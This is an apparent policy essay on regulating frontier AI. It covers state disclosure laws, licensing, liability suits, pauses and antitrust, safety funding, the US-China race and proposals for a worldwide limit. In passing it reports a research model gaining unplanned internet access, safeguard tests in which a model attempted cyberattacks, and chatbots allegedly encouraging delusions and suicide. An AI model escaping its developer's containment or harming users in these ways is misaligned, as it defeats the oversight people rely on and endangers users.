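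Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object to the whole approach because a single model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as training compute, which are poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating uses and effects instead. That is persuasive for discrimination or bad legal advice, but less so for the RAISE Act's main concerns, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Those harms depend on what the model can do, whatever the developer meant it for.

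The state laws require disclosure but let the companies decide what level of safety is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also seem to place little burden on the companies. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then endorsed it a month after the governor signed it. The laws may be temporary. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three let companies meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if Congress creates one.

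### Approval before release

No American law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to hold back models that had failed independent safety tests.

The effect of a licence would depend on what it covered. If one approval covered a model and everything built on it, AI would resemble GM maize, where a company spreads a fixed cost over an enormous market. If that approval cost $35 million, the amount seed companies say they spend on regulation for each new trait, it would take 7% of a year's revenue from a company just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold, and a negligible share from the leading companies. Such a rule would probably leave fewer companies in control of the technology, as regulation did with seeds. If every update needed fresh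 approval, or if officials changed the tests while a model was in training, AI would be more like American nuclear reactors in the 1970s.

Regulators would also need a meaningful test. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator can check a credit-scoring system against known outcomes, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task to check. Governments have made more progress in testing for specific dangers, as the Kimi K3 tests show, but those tests also show the limits of a national licence. The British and American agencies published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, but they had no authority over Moonshot, a Chinese company. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average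 since January 2026.

### Liability

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

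Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users write, probably does not protect AI companies much, because their chatbots produce the words themselves. If courts agree, AI companies will face a threat of lawsuits like the one over copyright that led websites to build elaborate filters. They will probably change their products by adding age checks, refusing more requests and monitoring conversations more closely. Liability can also push users towards products that no company controls, as it did after Napster closed, and people who dislike the filters could switch to open-weight models.

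Liability is less effective at preventing disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $100 billion expects to pay at most $1 billion. Legislators could address this by requiring insurance or making companies pay for near misses, but they have shown little interest so far. California dropped liability provisions from its AI safety law in 2025 after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

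### Pauses and antitrust law

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. As in the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, researchers stopped briefly, designed better containment and resumed work. But the 1974 pause covered the whole field for seven months, while OpenAI's lasted eleven days and its competitors kept working.

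A joint pause would raise a legal problem that the biologists never faced. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance.

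The Justice Department's 1969 case against the carmakers is a reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on how fast to innovate. A pause ordered by Congress or a regulator would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind a company that did not want to stop.

### Paying for safer AI

New York is spending $55 million on a new research centre at Binghamton that will evaluate advanced models and help the state review companies' safety plans. For comparison, California committed $3 billion to stem cell research in 2004.

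The solar subsidies suggest that public money can change which technology wins, but mainly when the subsidised product does the same job as the old one and gets cheaper as factories make more of it. Some AI safety work fits that description. If researchers found a way to train models that were easier to control and just as capable, companies would have reason to adopt it, and open publication would spread it abroad without a treaty. Much other safety work is closer to the catalytic converter, which carmakers hardly used until Congress set exhaust limits. Funding that work would probably achieve little without a standard that companies had to meet.

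Some defences do not involve AI companies. Wang and colleagues recommend strengthening defences at every step between a model and a harm. To guard against a model helping someone make a virus, for instance, governments can require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

### Does a country that regulates lose its lead?

The usual objection to rules on advanced AI is that China will not wait. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress did not enact. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it assumes that a lead won by going faster will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure.

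Abiri challenges the first assumption by citing Stanford University's finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The gap was still small in March 2026, when Stanford put it at 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026). But general benchmarks may understate the lead that matters to a government, as the hacking tests of Kimi K3 suggest. A short lead is not worth much, as Abiri says, but it is also easily lost.

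His case against the second assumption is uneven. He credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD, which is too strong, although tougher limits on cars' fuel use were associated with many more electric car patents. Europe's privacy law, however, halved the number of new apps. The burden depends on the rule. Having to report an incident within 72 hours will not make anyone lose a race, but a licensing system like the one for American reactors might.

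Abiri's argument is strongest on security. If rivals can copy a capability within months, a country that rushes to build dangerous capabilities without safeguards will soon face rivals that have them too. This applies best to models that leak or that developers release openly, and less well to models that stay on a company's own servers.

The race objection therefore has little force against the laws now in place, and none against the chip controls, which exist to preserve the American lead. It is much stronger against a long halt by one country. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep up their pace, an American pause of a year would put them ahead. But they might not keep it up, because part of their progress comes from distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among their current difficulties. When the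 leader stops, followers who learn from it slow down too, though nobody has measured by how much.

Some rivalry also comes from each side's guess about the other. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments have voiced concern about the risks. The superpowers agreed on nuclear limits once each thought it gained from them, without having to trust each other first.

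### The case for slowing down

Grace wrote in 2022 that people worried about AI were willing to attempt extraordinary feats of engineering to make it safe, but dismissed slowing it down as too ambitious. She thinks both ideas should be held to the same standard. Her idea of slowing down includes measures short of a global halt. Funders could move money towards less dangerous research, laboratories could agree on when to stop, journals could hold back sensitive results as physicists did to keep nuclear research from Germany, and governments could limit the supply of chips.

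Grace also argues that restraint is more common than people suppose. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. The example shows how strong caution can be and how much harm it can do. If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean more deaths, and some people she cites believe that AI would also reduce other risks to humanity.

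One objection to delay is that it can make later progress more abrupt. If governments stopped large training runs for two years while factories kept making chips and the world's stock doubled annually, developers would have four times the computing power when the pause ended. They could then make in one jump the progress that they would otherwise have made in steps, with less chance to notice problems on the way. AI researchers call this an overhang. Something similar happened on a small scale in the 1970s, when biologists waiting to work on natural human genes developed faster ways to read and make DNA.

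The severity of an overhang would depend on how the pause was designed. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a credible long limit would reduce the number made, just as the end of reactor orders ran down the American nuclear industry. Governments could also raise the limit in stages. Progress in algorithms is harder to limit. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, and people could keep finding them during a pause that covered only large training runs.

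Another objection is that careful developers will stop while careless ones carry on. This is a serious problem for voluntary restraint, because the companies that respond to an appeal are the ones most worried about safety. It is a much weaker argument against a law that binds every developer in a country. Such a law doesn't bind developers abroad, so the race objection still applies to them, with the added worry that whoever takes the lead may have lower standards.

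On balance, Grace is right that a temporary delay can be worthwhile if people use the time. The 1974 pause gave biologists time to design containment and learn that the hazard was small. American officials held back encryption for years, but that delay produced no comparable benefit, apart from whatever the intelligence agencies learned.

### A worldwide stop

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason (2026).

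Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, argues for such a limit. He proposes a permanent cap on the computation used to train any one model and a limit on how fast it runs, and argues that people could still have nearly all the benefits they want. His precedents include human cloning, editing inherited genes and advanced biological weapons, but none is a close parallel. Cloning rarely worked and few people wanted it, editing embryos has a small medical market, and the Soviet Union built biological weapons in secret after signing the treaty against them.

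A cap on compute would also have to be lower than it seemed in 2024. Aguirre then estimated that the leading systems used 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and he wanted development to stop well short of superhuman ability. Two years later, Anthropic was using no more than that for models that advanced the frontier, so a cap at the top of his range would have allowed them.

Governments have often changed a technology's form, where it was made or when it arrived, even when companies badly wanted to sell it. They have never stopped a technology worldwide when it was both profitable and easy to copy. CFCs were profitable, but they came from factories, and chemical companies could sell replacements. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and aren't sold to the public. Strong encryption was profitable and anyone could copy it, and governments loosened their controls within a few years of ordinary people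 needing it. A trained AI model is as easy to copy as an encryption program, but training a more powerful one still takes chips that very few companies can make. A worldwide limit on training would therefore have a better chance than one on models that people can already download.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026). That would be fast, given that governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. Access to chips could draw countries into an AI treaty, as limits on trade in CFCs drew them into the Montreal Protocol, if the United States were willing to sell chips to China in return for inspections.
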